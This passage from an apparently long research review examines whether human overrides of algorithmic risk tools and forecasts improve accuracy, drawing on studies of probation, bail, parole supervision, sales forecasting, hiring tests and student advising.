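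Overrides reduced accuracy even in a setting where they were uncommon. *Broken Legs, Clinical Overrides, and Recidivism Risk* (Guay and Parent, 2018) reports that staff overrode the LS/CMI for only 237 of 3,646 people on probation or recently out of custody (6.5%), lowering the risk level for 144 and raising it for 93. The AUC for those 237 people fell after the overrides. The paper found different results for upward and downward overrides, so the overall fall may not apply equally to both. With so few cases, a few overrides justified by a rare, decisive fact could easily go unnoticed. But if staff had been acting mainly on such facts, accuracy in this group should have risen sharply.

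In Minnesota, a committee sets the risk level of people leaving prison after a sexual offence, which determines how widely the authorities notify the community. The committee includes the prison's warden, a police officer, a treatment professional, a caseworker and someone from victim services. It may consider facts such as a debilitating illness or a stated intention to reoffend. In 2012 it overrode the actuarial tool in about half of all cases, which suggests it did not reserve overrides for rare exceptions. *Locally- v. globally-developed actuarial tools and professional judgment in predicting sexual recidivism*, Palo Alto University's summary of a study by Duwe and Rocque, reports that the overrides made prediction significantly worse. How much worse is uncertain, because only 26 of the 650 people in the study were arrested for a new sexual offence within four years, and the comparison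 of judgement with the tool covered only 441 of the 650.

Some of these researchers had a stake in the tools. Duwe had helped develop Minnesota's, and Wormith received royalties from sales of the LS/CMI. This is a reason for some caution, although the outcomes came from official records and results were similar across several tools in different places.

### When overrides improved a tool

The Static-99 is a ten-item tool for predicting sexual reoffending, which staff can complete from a person's file. In 2007 Hanson and colleagues found that supervising officers agreed poorly about when to override it, and that their overrides slightly reduced its accuracy. But accuracy increased when officers based their changes on risk factors from another assessment instrument.

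This is called an override, but it works much like adding facts to the formula, as Dawes and colleagues recommended. The other instrument tells officers in advance which facts to look for, and researchers have already tested whether those facts predict reoffending. An officer who uses it has less freedom to treat a bad interview or a shocking offence as an exception. Two of the tool's experts, Anderson and Hanson, therefore advised against adjusting it for other reasons, even when someone with a low score has committed a very violent offence.

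Clinicians don't always follow that advice. At an outpatient clinic that treated 100 men after sexual offences, clinicians overrode the Static-99 for 30 of them, in at least 17 cases without completing the second instrument. With the original ratings, each step up the tool's four risk levels was associated with an 87% higher rate of new police contact for a sexual offence. With the clinicians' adjusted ratings, the increase was 62%. Only 18 men had such contact during the follow-up, so the estimated difference is imprecise, but it doesn't support the clinicians' changes.

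### Could closer supervision hide good overrides?

All these audits have a possible flaw, because an officer who raises someone's risk level usually also sees that person more often. This closer supervision may prevent crimes, which would make a correct judgment of high risk look wrong. It may also expose offences that nobody would otherwise have noticed, which could make a mistaken judgment look right.

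Cohen and colleagues reply to the prevention argument by noting that 15.0% of people with overrides had a new arrest, whether they are grouped by their risk levels before or after the override. This comparison can't settle the matter because both groupings cover the same 27,480 people and the same arrests. The overall rates would be equal even if supervision had prevented thousands of crimes.

A better reply is that, if the officers were right about the risk, supervision must have prevented more than 60% of the arrests expected among the people they moved up. Officers moved about 5,100 people from low to low/moderate. The arrest rate was about 20% for people the tool itself scored as low/moderate, but 7.6% for those the officers moved there. Supervision at that level would also have had to have this effect only on the people officers had moved, since those with low/moderate scores were still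 arrested at the usual rate.

Research on supervision makes such a large effect hard to believe. LaForest studied parole in Pennsylvania, where a cut-off on a risk score determines how intensively officers supervise someone. People just above and just below the cut-off are very similar, so a sudden difference in their outcomes should come from the supervision. He also used the fact that the interviewers who choose special conditions, such as curfews, are assigned almost at random. Overall, more supervision led to more parole violations but had little effect on new arrests. *The Impacts of Parole Supervision* (Brinkman, Jordan and Neal, 2026) studies a reform that cut parole terms from 12 months to 6. Fewer people went back to prison because far fewer had their parole revoked for breaking its rules. The rate of return for new crimes did not change.

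So supervision seems to reveal rule-breaking much more than it prevents crime. An audit that counted parole violations as reoffending could make upward overrides look far better than they were. The federal audit is less vulnerable to either problem because it counted only arrests for new crimes, not technical violations. Supervision may be more effective in other places, and may greatly benefit a few people, but prevention probably can't explain why the officers' risk levels predicted so much less well.

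Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, take the opposite view of upward overrides. They studied people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. Each person was assigned to standard, high or specialised supervision based on a score from 1 to 10, but officers could override the assignment. They focused on 8,352 people whose scores were next to a cut-off. Among people whose officers followed the tool, 62% were arrested again within three years, compared with 55% of the 1,254 people whose officers tightened supervision. After adjusting for various characteristics, they estimated the difference at 5.2 to 8.0 percentage points and concluded that the stricter supervision had reduced reoffending. They found no significant difference for the 941 people whose officers relaxed supervision.

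The federal researchers saw low arrest rates after upward overrides as a sign of poor forecasting, while Assamidanov and Powell see them as a sign of effective supervision. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what would have happened to the same people without the override. The Georgia paper says it relies on the random assignment of officers to parolees, but its main calculation doesn't use the officer's identity. It compares people whom officers chose for stricter supervision with people they did not choose, and adjusts for recorded differences.

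The people under tightened supervision had more prior arrests for violence than those for whom officers followed the tool (1.3 on average against 0.9), but fewer for drugs (1.3 against 1.9) and property crime (1.9 against 2.2), and they had spent longer in prison. Officers may have been responding to the seriousness of past offences, although people with many minor offences are often the ones who are arrested again. Assamidanov and Powell argue that the true benefit must be larger than their estimate because officers tightened supervision for people they thought more dangerous. That follows only if the officers judged the risk correctly, which is still in question.

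The results for relaxed supervision also fit poorly with a large preventive effect. If tightening supervision cut arrests by 5 to 8 points, relaxing it should have raised them, unless officers were very good at finding people who didn't need it. It seems more likely that the level of supervision made little difference to arrests. The officers may still have been right to relax it, because they saved time without a visible rise in arrests.

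Many overrides may be attempts to change how someone is supervised or helped, rather than forecasts of risk. Frechette and Lussier (2023), in *Betting Against the Odds*, examined the records of 15,744 adults in Québec to see who received an override of the LS/CMI. Overrides were rare and occurred under a few specific combinations of circumstances. They concluded that overrides stem from a perceived gap between predicting someone's risk and managing it. At the Québec youth centre, a senior manager said that staff had used overrides to change the intensity of the help a young person received. An officer who wants a treatment place for someone may have to raise the risk level to get it. Such an override reflects the third motive described at the start, a different view of which action would help, but in the records it looks like a bad prediction. A service could avoid this confusion by letting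 staff change the supervision without changing the risk level.

### Bail and the missing outcomes

Unlike parole records, which contain an outcome for everyone, bail records have no outcome for defendants the judge detained. This selective labels problem prevents a simple before-and-after audit. A second difficulty is that judges differ in how strict they want to be. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a method that addresses both problems and applied it to 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city.

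The city's algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court and of a new arrest, and recommends detaining the highest-risk defendants, about 16% of them all. The judges released 54% of the defendants it recommended detaining and detained 12% of those it recommended releasing.

The study first holds strictness constant by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 80%, the algorithm releases the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who departs from the recommendation only because she prefers a different cut-off will release the same people as this algorithm, so the same share of them will miss court or be arrested again (which the study calls misconduct). If the misconduct rate among the people she releases is higher or lower than among those the algorithm releases, she must have ranked people differently. The Dane County comparison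 between the judge and the score's recommendations did not adjust for strictness, which gave the more lenient side an advantage.

The next difficulty is that judges detained some of the people whom the algorithm would have released, so there is no record of how they would have behaved if released. The study addresses this by using the court's rota, which assigns judges almost at random among defendants arrested at about the same time. Each judge therefore sees much the same mix of defendants, and if all the low-scoring ones were released, the misconduct rate among them should be about the same for every judge.

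Some judges release almost all low-scoring defendants, so their records can be used to estimate the misconduct rate if all of these defendants were released. Suppose one group of judges releases 85% of them and sees misconduct in 12% of those cases, while another releases 95% and sees 14%. A straight line through these two points reaches 15% at a release rate of 100%. That is the estimated misconduct rate for the algorithm, which would release all of them. If a judge who releases 80% of defendants has a misconduct rate of 17%, her choices have raised the misconduct rate by 2 percentage points.

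Angelova and colleagues repeated this calculation at many cut-offs to match each judge's release rate. The algorithm recommended releasing just over 80% of defendants, and the estimated misconduct rate for this group was 13.8%. The judges' decisions raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates.

Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to be reliable, so the study estimated the overall share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, which was 90% after allowing for chance. Nearly 70% did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people, although the margin of error on that figure is almost 30 points either way.

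Experienced judges appear to have done worse than a lottery at choosing whom to release. They released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everyone had been released. These figures imply that only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, so on the whole the judges detained the safer ones. The 9% is very uncertain, because a small error in the 14.7% changes it a lot, and anything from zero to about 20% would be compatible with the data. Releasing everyone would still have produced slightly more misconduct in total, because more people would have been free.

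Without the random assignment, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm. The figure is 0% if every detained person would have offended, and 98% if all of them would have behaved well. The straight lines narrow that range greatly, so the result depends heavily on them. Angelova and colleagues therefore also used the lines only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate, and assumed the extremes for the few remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The result also held when they counted only violent crimes, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its estimated cost to society.

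The study tests a limited kind of case-specific information. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link. They could see facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as details of the charge, signs of mental illness or the lack of a telephone number, but they hadn't spent months with the defendant, as a counsellor may have done with a student.

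### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of the judges, or only about six people, did better than the algorithm, and the margin of error is wide enough that the true number could be close to zero. But the differences between judges seem to reflect skill. When the researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, a judge whose misconduct rate was 1 point worse than the algorithm's in the first half was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second.

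To study the differences, the researchers divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group according to their likely performance. The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation didn't predict which group a judge belonged to. The only clear difference in background was that former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

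The groups also used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way. Angelova and colleagues built models that predicted each group's release decisions from those facts alone, similar to the models of judges that Kaufmann and Wittmann reviewed. The stronger judges made better decisions than their model did, so information outside the algorithm's data was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their model, which means they would have decided better by following their usual pattern and ignoring other information.

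In a survey, the stronger judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances when deciding whether to set money bail, while the weaker ones said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. In the court records, weaker judges were especially unlikely to release people with no telephone number or an address in another state, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They paid less attention than the stronger judges to violent charges and to warnings in the report, which did predict misconduct.

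Recent shocking cases also influenced them. Occasionally, a judge heard the case of someone accused of committing murder, rape or another serious violent crime while on release for an earlier charge. A different judge had usually granted that release, so the case was almost no guide to the next defendant's risk. Yet over the following four shifts, the weaker judges' release rates fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rates hardly changed. The later defendants were no more dangerous than those before them. Random errors like this can outweigh real knowledge, as in the earlier example of a counsellor whose mood affects her adjustments.

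The stronger judges may have succeeded partly by setting better release conditions, not just by forecasting misconduct. They were about 9 points more likely than the weaker judges to require treatment or other conditions related to drugs and alcohol, and about 13 points more likely to order supervision before trial. The weaker judges were about 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment prevented some misconduct, the stronger judges would appear to forecast better than they did. The study can't separate the effect of the conditions from that of forecasting. The distinction may matter little to defendants, but it matters to an institution that hopes to improve its decisions by teaching staff to predict.

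### Leniency towards the young

The bail study can treat the release of a risky defendant as a mistake because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. Sentencing judges have wider aims, and Angelova and colleagues note that this makes it hard to measure how their discretion affects accuracy. For example, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia, who saw risk scores at sentencing, were lenient towards young defendants.

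An audit like the federal one would count this leniency as poor prediction, even if the judge accepted the score's forecast but thought that people so young deserved another chance. Court records don't show what she predicted, but the pattern of overrides gives a clue to her reasons. Virginia's score already includes age, so a judge who is lenient towards young defendants in general isn't relying on a fact that the algorithm lacks. She might be if she spared one 19-year-old because he had just joined the army. A generally lenient judge has either underestimated how strongly youth predicts reoffending or decided that it should count in the defendant's favour anyway. Stevenson and Doleac think the departures point to other objectives, which seems plausible because courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Better forecasts would not change the mind of a judge who is lenient for that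 reason. Whether she should be free to act on her view is a legal question that measuring accuracy can't answer.

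## Records of adjustments in sales forecasting and hiring

A company that forecasts its sales rarely has a problem with selective labels, because it sees what customers buy whatever the forecast was. Suppose its software forecasts sales of 600 bottles of shampoo, a planner raises the forecast to 650, and customers buy 580. The software was wrong by 20 bottles and the planner by 70, so the adjustment added 50 bottles of error. *Phorecaster365* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting drug sales, calls this change in error "forecast value added". It equals the error before an adjustment minus the error after it, which is −50 bottles here. A positive value means the adjustment helped.

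Planners may well choose the hardest forecasts to adjust, but each adjusted forecast can still be compared fairly with the unadjusted one for the same product and month. Comparing planners with one another is hard, since some may get more difficult products. Sales are also an imperfect record of demand, because when a shop orders too little and runs out, nobody counts the customers who leave without buying.

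### Forecasts at four companies

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, the best-known study of such records, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from a drug company, a food company, a maker of household cleaning products and a retailer. At each company, software made forecasts from past sales, and planners then changed some of them, supposedly to allow for exceptional events. On average, the changes improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Larger changes tended to help more, while smaller ones often made forecasts less accurate. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

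The details come from an earlier working paper, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), which covers 66,068 forecasts for 1,536 products. Planners adjusted between 61% and 92% of forecasts at the three manufacturers, but only 8% to 14% at the retailer, where four people had to make over 26,000 forecasts each week. The table shows the error in the adjusted forecasts as a percentage of actual sales.

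| | Number | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

For the manufacturers, downward changes cut the error by about 20 percentage points and upward changes added about 10. Together these give an average gain of 3.6 points, which matches the figure in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007). Fildes and Goodwin say that a ban on upward changes would have raised the gain to over 20 points. That seems to be the average over only the downward changes that would remain. Averaged over all the forecasts the planners had changed, the gain would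 be about 9 points.

The manufacturers' upward changes slightly reduced the median error, so a minority of very bad changes must have pushed up the average. The study also measures error as a percentage of actual sales, which makes upward changes look worse. If a forecast is 100 and sales are 50, the error is 100%; if sales are 200, it is 50%. Suppose a product is equally likely to sell 50, 100 or 200 units. A forecast of 100 has an average error of 50%, but a forecast of 50 has an average error of 42%. A planner could therefore improve her record by cutting forecasts, even if she knew nothing about the products.

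This can't be the whole explanation, because downward changes were also more often in the right direction, and that doesn't depend on the error measure. The next table shows how often sales were on the side of the software's forecast that the planner expected, with changes split at the median size for each company and direction.

| | Smaller changes | Larger changes |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 55% | 74% |
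| Manufacturers, downward | 63% | 79% |
| Retailer, upward | 36% | 61% |
| Retailer, downward | 77% | 82% |

### Information and optimism

Fildes and colleagues attribute the effect of an adjustment's size to the information behind it. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to answer for it if sales don't rise, so she probably has reliable information, such as a confirmed promotion. With only a rumour, she may hedge by adding 5%. Many small changes seem to have been based on even less evidence. Fildes and Goodwin suspect that planners sometimes adjusted a forecast slightly to show they were doing their job. A consultant also told them that review meetings change more of the forecasts discussed early, before people tire.

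Planners can find a reason for almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones. One explanation for a rise in sales was that customers had stocked up before a price increase. When someone asked why customers hadn't done the same the year before, the answer was that interest rates had been high then. Such explanations make adjusting the forecast feel justified, but they are seldom much use for predicting sales.

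Optimism is the most likely reason for the difference between upward and downward changes. Planners often raise forecasts ahead of a promotion or a price cut, and colleagues in sales and marketing tend to be enthusiastic about both. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 34% were in the wrong direction and another 32% were in the right direction but too large. Fildes and colleagues checked whether planners had only got the timing wrong, so that the extra sales arrived a month late. If so, upward changes made right after a change in the wrong direction should rarely have been in the wrong direction themselves, but 43% were.

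The same optimism harms downward changes much less. An optimistic planner who hears that a big customer is leaving will probably cut the forecast by too little, but that still brings it closer to actual sales. Changes in the right direction but too small were the most common result of the manufacturers' downward changes, at 47%. But an optimistic increase can easily fail the size condition, which requires a change to be less than twice the size needed.

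### When a forecast is really a decision about stock

The retailer's upward changes doubled the average error, which optimism alone seems unlikely to explain. Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners often weren't forecasting expected sales. If the software predicted sales of 500 units, a planner might enter 550 because that much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. Like the counsellor who weighs the errors differently, this planner isn't predicting a different outcome. Her entry is a poor forecast by the study's measure, but her decision about stock may be sensible.

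Nobody at the retailer had worked out whether the planners' changes were sensible. The planners had never decided how much risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their changes led to too much stock. They also called the adjusted figures "forecasts", so other managers could easily have mistaken them for expected sales.

People may still mix forecasting with stock decisions when told to keep them apart. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, describe earlier experiments in which forecasters allowed for stock targets even though researchers told them to predict the most likely demand and rewarded them for accuracy. In their own experiment with 313 people, most of them experienced forecasters, a high stock target led to more over-forecasting when there was a promotion.

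Profit is a better test of a stocking decision than forecast error because it includes the costs of unsold goods and missed sales. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured how merchants' freedom to override a data-driven tool affected profit at a car spare-parts retailer. They note that most firms allow such overrides because managers might have private information.

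### Averaging the model and the manager

A company can also ask a manager for her own forecast and average it with the model's. Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, tested this in five business forecasting situations. The combination always did better than the model or the manager alone. On average, it explained 9 percentage points more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, a 16% improvement. They also examined a simple rule that weights each forecast 50%.

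The average of the model's and the manager's forecasts can beat both because some of their errors cancel out. If the model forecasts 100 units, the manager forecasts 140 and sales are 125, they are wrong by 25 and 15, but their average is wrong by only 5. If both forecasts are too low, the average lies between them and can't beat the better one, so the benefit of averaging depends on how often the two err in opposite directions.

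Let the model's mean squared error be 1 and the manager's v, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. If neither is biased, the mean squared error of the 50/50 average is

(1 + v + 2ρ√v) / 4.

This is below 1, the model's own error, whenever v + 2ρ√v is less than 3. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the average is more accurate than the model as long as the manager's mean squared error is less than three times the model's. If the correlation is 0.5, the limit is about 1.7 times. A manager who mostly reads the same sales figures as the model will make many of the same errors, so she must forecast almost as well as the model for the average to improve on it.

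Averaging a planner's forecast with the software's works less well when she has already seen the software's forecast, because it then only halves her adjustment. Fildes and colleagues tested this on later data from the same companies. For the retailer's upward changes, halving reduced the average error from 47.7% to 38.5%, but the software's unadjusted forecasts had an even lower error of 30.3%. For its downward changes, halving raised the error from 23.6% to 27.8%, because most of these cuts were in the right direction and often too small.

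A better method was to estimate from earlier data how much weight to give the software's forecast and the planner's change, separately for upward and downward changes. This reduced the retailer's errors to 27.4% for upward changes and 18.9% for downward ones. It had little effect on downward changes at the manufacturers, where planners were already giving their information about the right weight. Some of the retailer's gain may come from correcting the software rather than the planners. The weights could also stop working if planners learned about them, since a planner who expects the company to halve her changes can double them.

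Even good weights apply to a whole class of changes, so a planner's change based on a signed order gets the same weight as one based on a hunch. Averaging had the same weakness in the experiment by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong.

### Adjusting machine-learning forecasts

The software at these four companies was a weak benchmark. At the retailer, repeating the previous week's sales would have been more accurate. For the forecasts that the retailer's planners lowered, the average error was 40.9% for the software, 28.5% for the planners and 24.5% for the previous week's figure. The planners had noticed that something was wrong with these forecasts, but that simple rule would have corrected them better. The manufacturers' downward changes are more impressive, because the planners' error was 26.6%, compared with 41.4% for repeating the previous month's sales.

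A better model should leave planners fewer errors of this kind to correct. Researchers at the university KLU examined 30 million forecasts from an AI provider and a large European grocery retailer. KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* reports that planners' changes did not improve accuracy on average, and that optimism again made forecasts worse. An average over so many forecasts could still include useful changes to a few products.

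Planners may also react differently to a model they think of as AI. Walton College's *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* summarises two laboratory experiments and a study of about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was switching to AI forecasts. After poor performance, managers made larger adjustments when the forecasts came from AI. A larger adjustment makes sense if the error reveals a lasting change, such as a new competitor. If the error was random, the next forecast needs no correction, and a larger adjustment does more harm.

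In *Forecast value added in demand planning*, Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2024) reanalysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustments improved accuracy for only just over half of products, with much variation between datasets. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while large downward ones were especially useful. The researchers found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. Planners often seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less informative cues. In *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts*, a talk on the same data, Fildes and Goodwin (2024) said that a large error in the previous forecast, for example, can prompt an adjustment.

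If planners add so little on average, a company could ask less of them. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) proposes a method that limits their involvement and performs about as well as more traditional methods. It cut planning time by 38% in an online experiment. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) has a language model revise the forecasts instead, but only in set ways and with evidence for each revision. That could prevent unsupported changes, though the model can't use information from a customer's phone call unless someone gives it that information.

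### Exceptions to a hiring test

Hiring records also have missing outcomes, since nobody knows how long a rejected applicant would have stayed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) dealt with this in *Discretion in Hiring* by comparing managers. They studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test of skills, personality and job fit, which rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred.

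Turnover was a serious problem for these firms, which paid for workers' first weeks of training. Half of the workers who had left by the end of the study had stayed no more than 99 days. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed substantially longer than those hired without it, after adjusting for differences between locations and over time. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows 18 days longer than reds.

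Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Suppose two managers each hire ten people from similar applicants. One hires ten greens. The other hires seven greens and three yellows, because she thinks from the interviews that those three are better than their scores. If she is right, her hires should stay at least as long as his. If she has no good reason for picking the yellows, her hires should leave sooner.

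The records, which include 91,000 people hired by 445 managers after testing began, fit the second case. Managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner, even after adjusting for applicants' scores. On the whole, whatever these managers knew about the people they made exceptions for did not make up for the lower scores. Some of the exceptions may still have been good, but the study cannot show which.

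The comparison could mislead in two ways. The data don't include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had turned her down would appear to have made an exception. A manager might also make more exceptions in a month when the green applicants were unusually weak in ways the test missed, and her hires would then be worse even if her judgment was good. Hoffman and colleagues ran further analyses to limit both problems, but a trial that randomly gave some managers less discretion would be more convincing.

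A manager could also object that she was willing to hire someone who would leave sooner if that person did better work. The researchers had data on output per hour, such as the number of calls a worker handled, for about a quarter of the hires, and they found no evidence that exceptions led to higher output. Managers probably weren't sacrificing tenure for teamwork either, because these employees worked alone. The output data come from only some of the firms and don't measure how well someone did each task. But for the objection to hold, managers must have been choosing for some other quality that mattered to the firm, and it is hard to think of one that would matter much in such simple jobs.

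This result may not carry over to jobs where performance is harder to measure and a test captures less of it. The managers were recruiters who probably didn't supervise the people they hired, so they may have had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

### Signs that an adjustment will help

In the sales records, the most useful changes were large and downward. Size seems to matter mainly as a sign of how good the planner's information is. If a company refused every change below 20%, planners might therefore just make more changes slightly above 20%. When Fildes and colleagues removed the smaller half of all changes from the data, accuracy did not improve. Small changes do little harm individually, and many of the small downward ones were in the right direction. A better argument against small changes is that they take time. At the drug company, managers spent about 80 hours a month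 in forecast review meetings.

Downward adjustments did well because they went against what people in a sales company want to believe. In another institution, adjustments in a different direction may deserve distrust. A counsellor who hopes her students will graduate may be too quick to lower their risk scores, and a probation officer who fears missing a dangerous person may be too quick to raise scores.

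When planners adjusted a forecast in the same direction as the latest change in sales, they cut the median error by 6 points if sales had been rising and by 12 if they had been falling. Adjustments in the opposite direction made little difference. Fildes and colleagues suggest that adjustments in the same direction helped because the event the planner had in mind was already affecting sales and continued to do so the following month.

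Whether adjustments help also depends on the model. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* points out that models predict poorly when they have little history to learn from and are slow to reflect changing conditions. This fits the lending trial, where discretion improved credit risk only for the most obscure firms. Adjustments may also help in economic forecasting, because economists can use news that their models don't contain. *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared economists' adjusted forecasts with the same models' mechanical forecasts and found that the adjustments improved accuracy more often than not.

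How often someone makes exceptions is a less reliable sign. Recruiters who made more exceptions did worse, but in the bail study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, the stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often. The reason for an exception should be more informative, but companies rarely keep usable records of reasons. Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, and 69% of companies claimed to record why they changed forecasts. But none of the four companies whose meetings the researchers observed did so effectively, and some planners could not explain their own past changes from their notes.

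## Student dropout and advising

Case-specific information should matter a lot in education because teachers see the same students every week and advisers may follow them for years. By comparison, a bail judge may spend five minutes on a defendant, and many sales planners never meet a customer. Unlike forecasters, advisers also have to choose how to help, and the facts that lead to a good choice may hardly change the forecast.

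### Forecasts before and after the first grades

In 2019, nine teachers on a Dutch vocational programme in sports predicted which of 95 new students would drop out in their first year. They made their predictions at the start of the programme, and six of them made new ones after ten weeks. Researchers compared the teachers' predictions with those of three machine-learning algorithms trained on data from the four previous intakes. Of the new students, 24 dropped out.

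At the start, the algorithms used each student's earlier grades, some administrative data, and the results of intake tests and a questionnaire. The teachers had talked to the students, watched them in class and noticed who was missing in the first week. The average of the teachers' forecasts ranked the students somewhat better than the algorithms did. The teachers' top six or so candidates for dropping out all left, and the algorithms had not singled them out.

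The correlation between an individual teacher's ranking and the outcome averaged 0.16, where 0 is what guessing would produce, and only one of the nine teachers did clearly better than chance. Averaging the teachers' rankings cancelled some of their errors.

Ten weeks later, the algorithms also had the first grades and attendance records. Both the teachers and the algorithms made better forecasts than before, but the algorithms were now more accurate than the teachers. Much of what the teachers had noticed in the first week was probably in the database by then. Sarbin's counsellors never had this early advantage, because the equation they were compared with already included the students' aptitude scores and school records. In October, an adviser therefore probably has more to add to a score from enrolment than to one that includes last week's grades.

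The evidence that either teachers or algorithms predicted better is weak, both at the start and after ten weeks. The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times likelier the data are if there is a difference than if there is none. At the start, the factor was about 60 for teachers beating chance, which is strong evidence, but only 1.8 for their average beating the algorithms. After ten weeks, the factor for a difference between teachers and algorithms was 0.5, which slightly favours no difference. The pandemic also began partway through the year, and the college let more students stay than usual, so some students may have stayed only because the rules changed.

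The researchers then averaged the teachers' forecasts with those of the best algorithm. The combined ranking found more of the students who left (better sensitivity), but the share of flagged students who left (precision) was no better. On a list of fixed length, finding more leavers raises both measures, but precision rises less when the list is longer. If a college invites 20 students for a talk and 10 of them are leavers instead of 9, sensitivity rises from 38% to 42% and precision from 45% to 50%. On a list of 60 students, one more leaver still adds 4 points to sensitivity but less than 2 to precision. The gain from averaging therefore probably came far down the list, which is little use to a college with time to see only a few students.

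### Knowledge that changes the help

At Georgia State University, a student told an adviser that a health condition made it hard to walk far. The adviser made a timetable with classrooms close together. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) uses this case to show how an adviser can act on information that no algorithm has in its data.

Knowing about the condition may have done little to help predict whether the student would leave. Many students with health conditions graduate, and if this student's condition had already caused absences, a score that includes attendance would reflect them. But the condition made a large difference to what the adviser should do. Suppose that students with the condition have a 40% risk of dropping out on an ordinary timetable and a 25% risk on a compact one, while students without it have a 40% risk on either. An adviser who learns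 that a student on an ordinary timetable has the condition should still forecast a 40% risk, but now knows that a compact timetable would lower it by 15 percentage points.

Schechtman and colleagues call an action "expertly targeted" if it improves the student's outcome, if the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and if it works better because of the circumstance the adviser knew about. The last condition is a comparison of two benefits. Let U be 1 for students with the health condition and 0 for the others, and let A be 1 for a compact timetable and 0 for an ordinary one. The condition requires

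The probability that a student stays with advising (A = 1) minus the probability without it (A = 0) is greater for students with U = 1 than for students with U = 0.

With the figures above, the left side is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15 and the right side is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0. These probabilities describe what would happen if an adviser gave or withheld the timetable, which may differ from what happened to the students who received it.

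That difference makes expertise very hard to prove from records. Schechtman and colleagues show that two different situations can produce identical data. Imagine two universities where advisers help 75% of students, 83% of the students they help do well, and none of the rest do. At one university, the advisers recognise and help the students who will benefit most, while at the other they choose students at random and the help works equally often for everyone. Someone with only the logs and the grades could not tell which university had the skilled advisers.

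### Testing the advisers' logs

Georgia State has unusually detailed logs from Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS), a programme for students who were from low-income families or the first in their family to go to college. Starting in 2016, 520 new students at Georgia State each had an adviser with about 150 students, half the university's usual number. The advisers could see each student's risk rating. They reviewed degree plans and contacted students when an alert suggested trouble. Five advisers worked on the programme over four years and logged 5,269 meetings. After each meeting, they recorded what they had done from a list of 20 interventions and could add a comment.

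Schechtman and colleagues could not prove from the logs that advisers had expertise, so they tested for weaker evidence of it. If advisers use knowledge missing from the recorded data to choose help that works, then students who receive a given intervention should usually have different outcomes from students with the same recorded data who don't. The researchers adapted this test from one that Alur and colleagues designed for forecasts.

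To test whether interventions were connected with grades beyond what the enrolment data explain, the researchers paired students whose data at enrolment were nearly the same. In some pairs, one student worked on a degree plan with an adviser that term and the other did not. If there were no such connection, the student who received the intervention would be as likely as the other to get the better grades. A computer therefore swapped the two students' interventions at random, with a 50% chance for each pair, and repeated this many times. If interventions and grades were more closely linked in the real data than in nearly all the swapped versions, chance was a poor explanation for the link.

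Only pairs that differ in both intervention and outcome affect the result. If the student with the degree plan had the better grades in 65 of 100 such pairs, coin tosses would produce a split at least that favourable only about twice in a thousand tries.

Schechtman and colleagues also looked for links with bad outcomes, because advisers may concentrate on students in trouble. Five of the 20 interventions passed the test:

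- Students who worked on a degree plan with an adviser were more likely to have a grade average of at least 3.5 that term.
- Students who received a recommended timetable were more likely to enrol for the next term.
- Students whose adviser corrected their timetable, warned them about their progress or told them to make an appointment were less likely to reach the 3.5 average.

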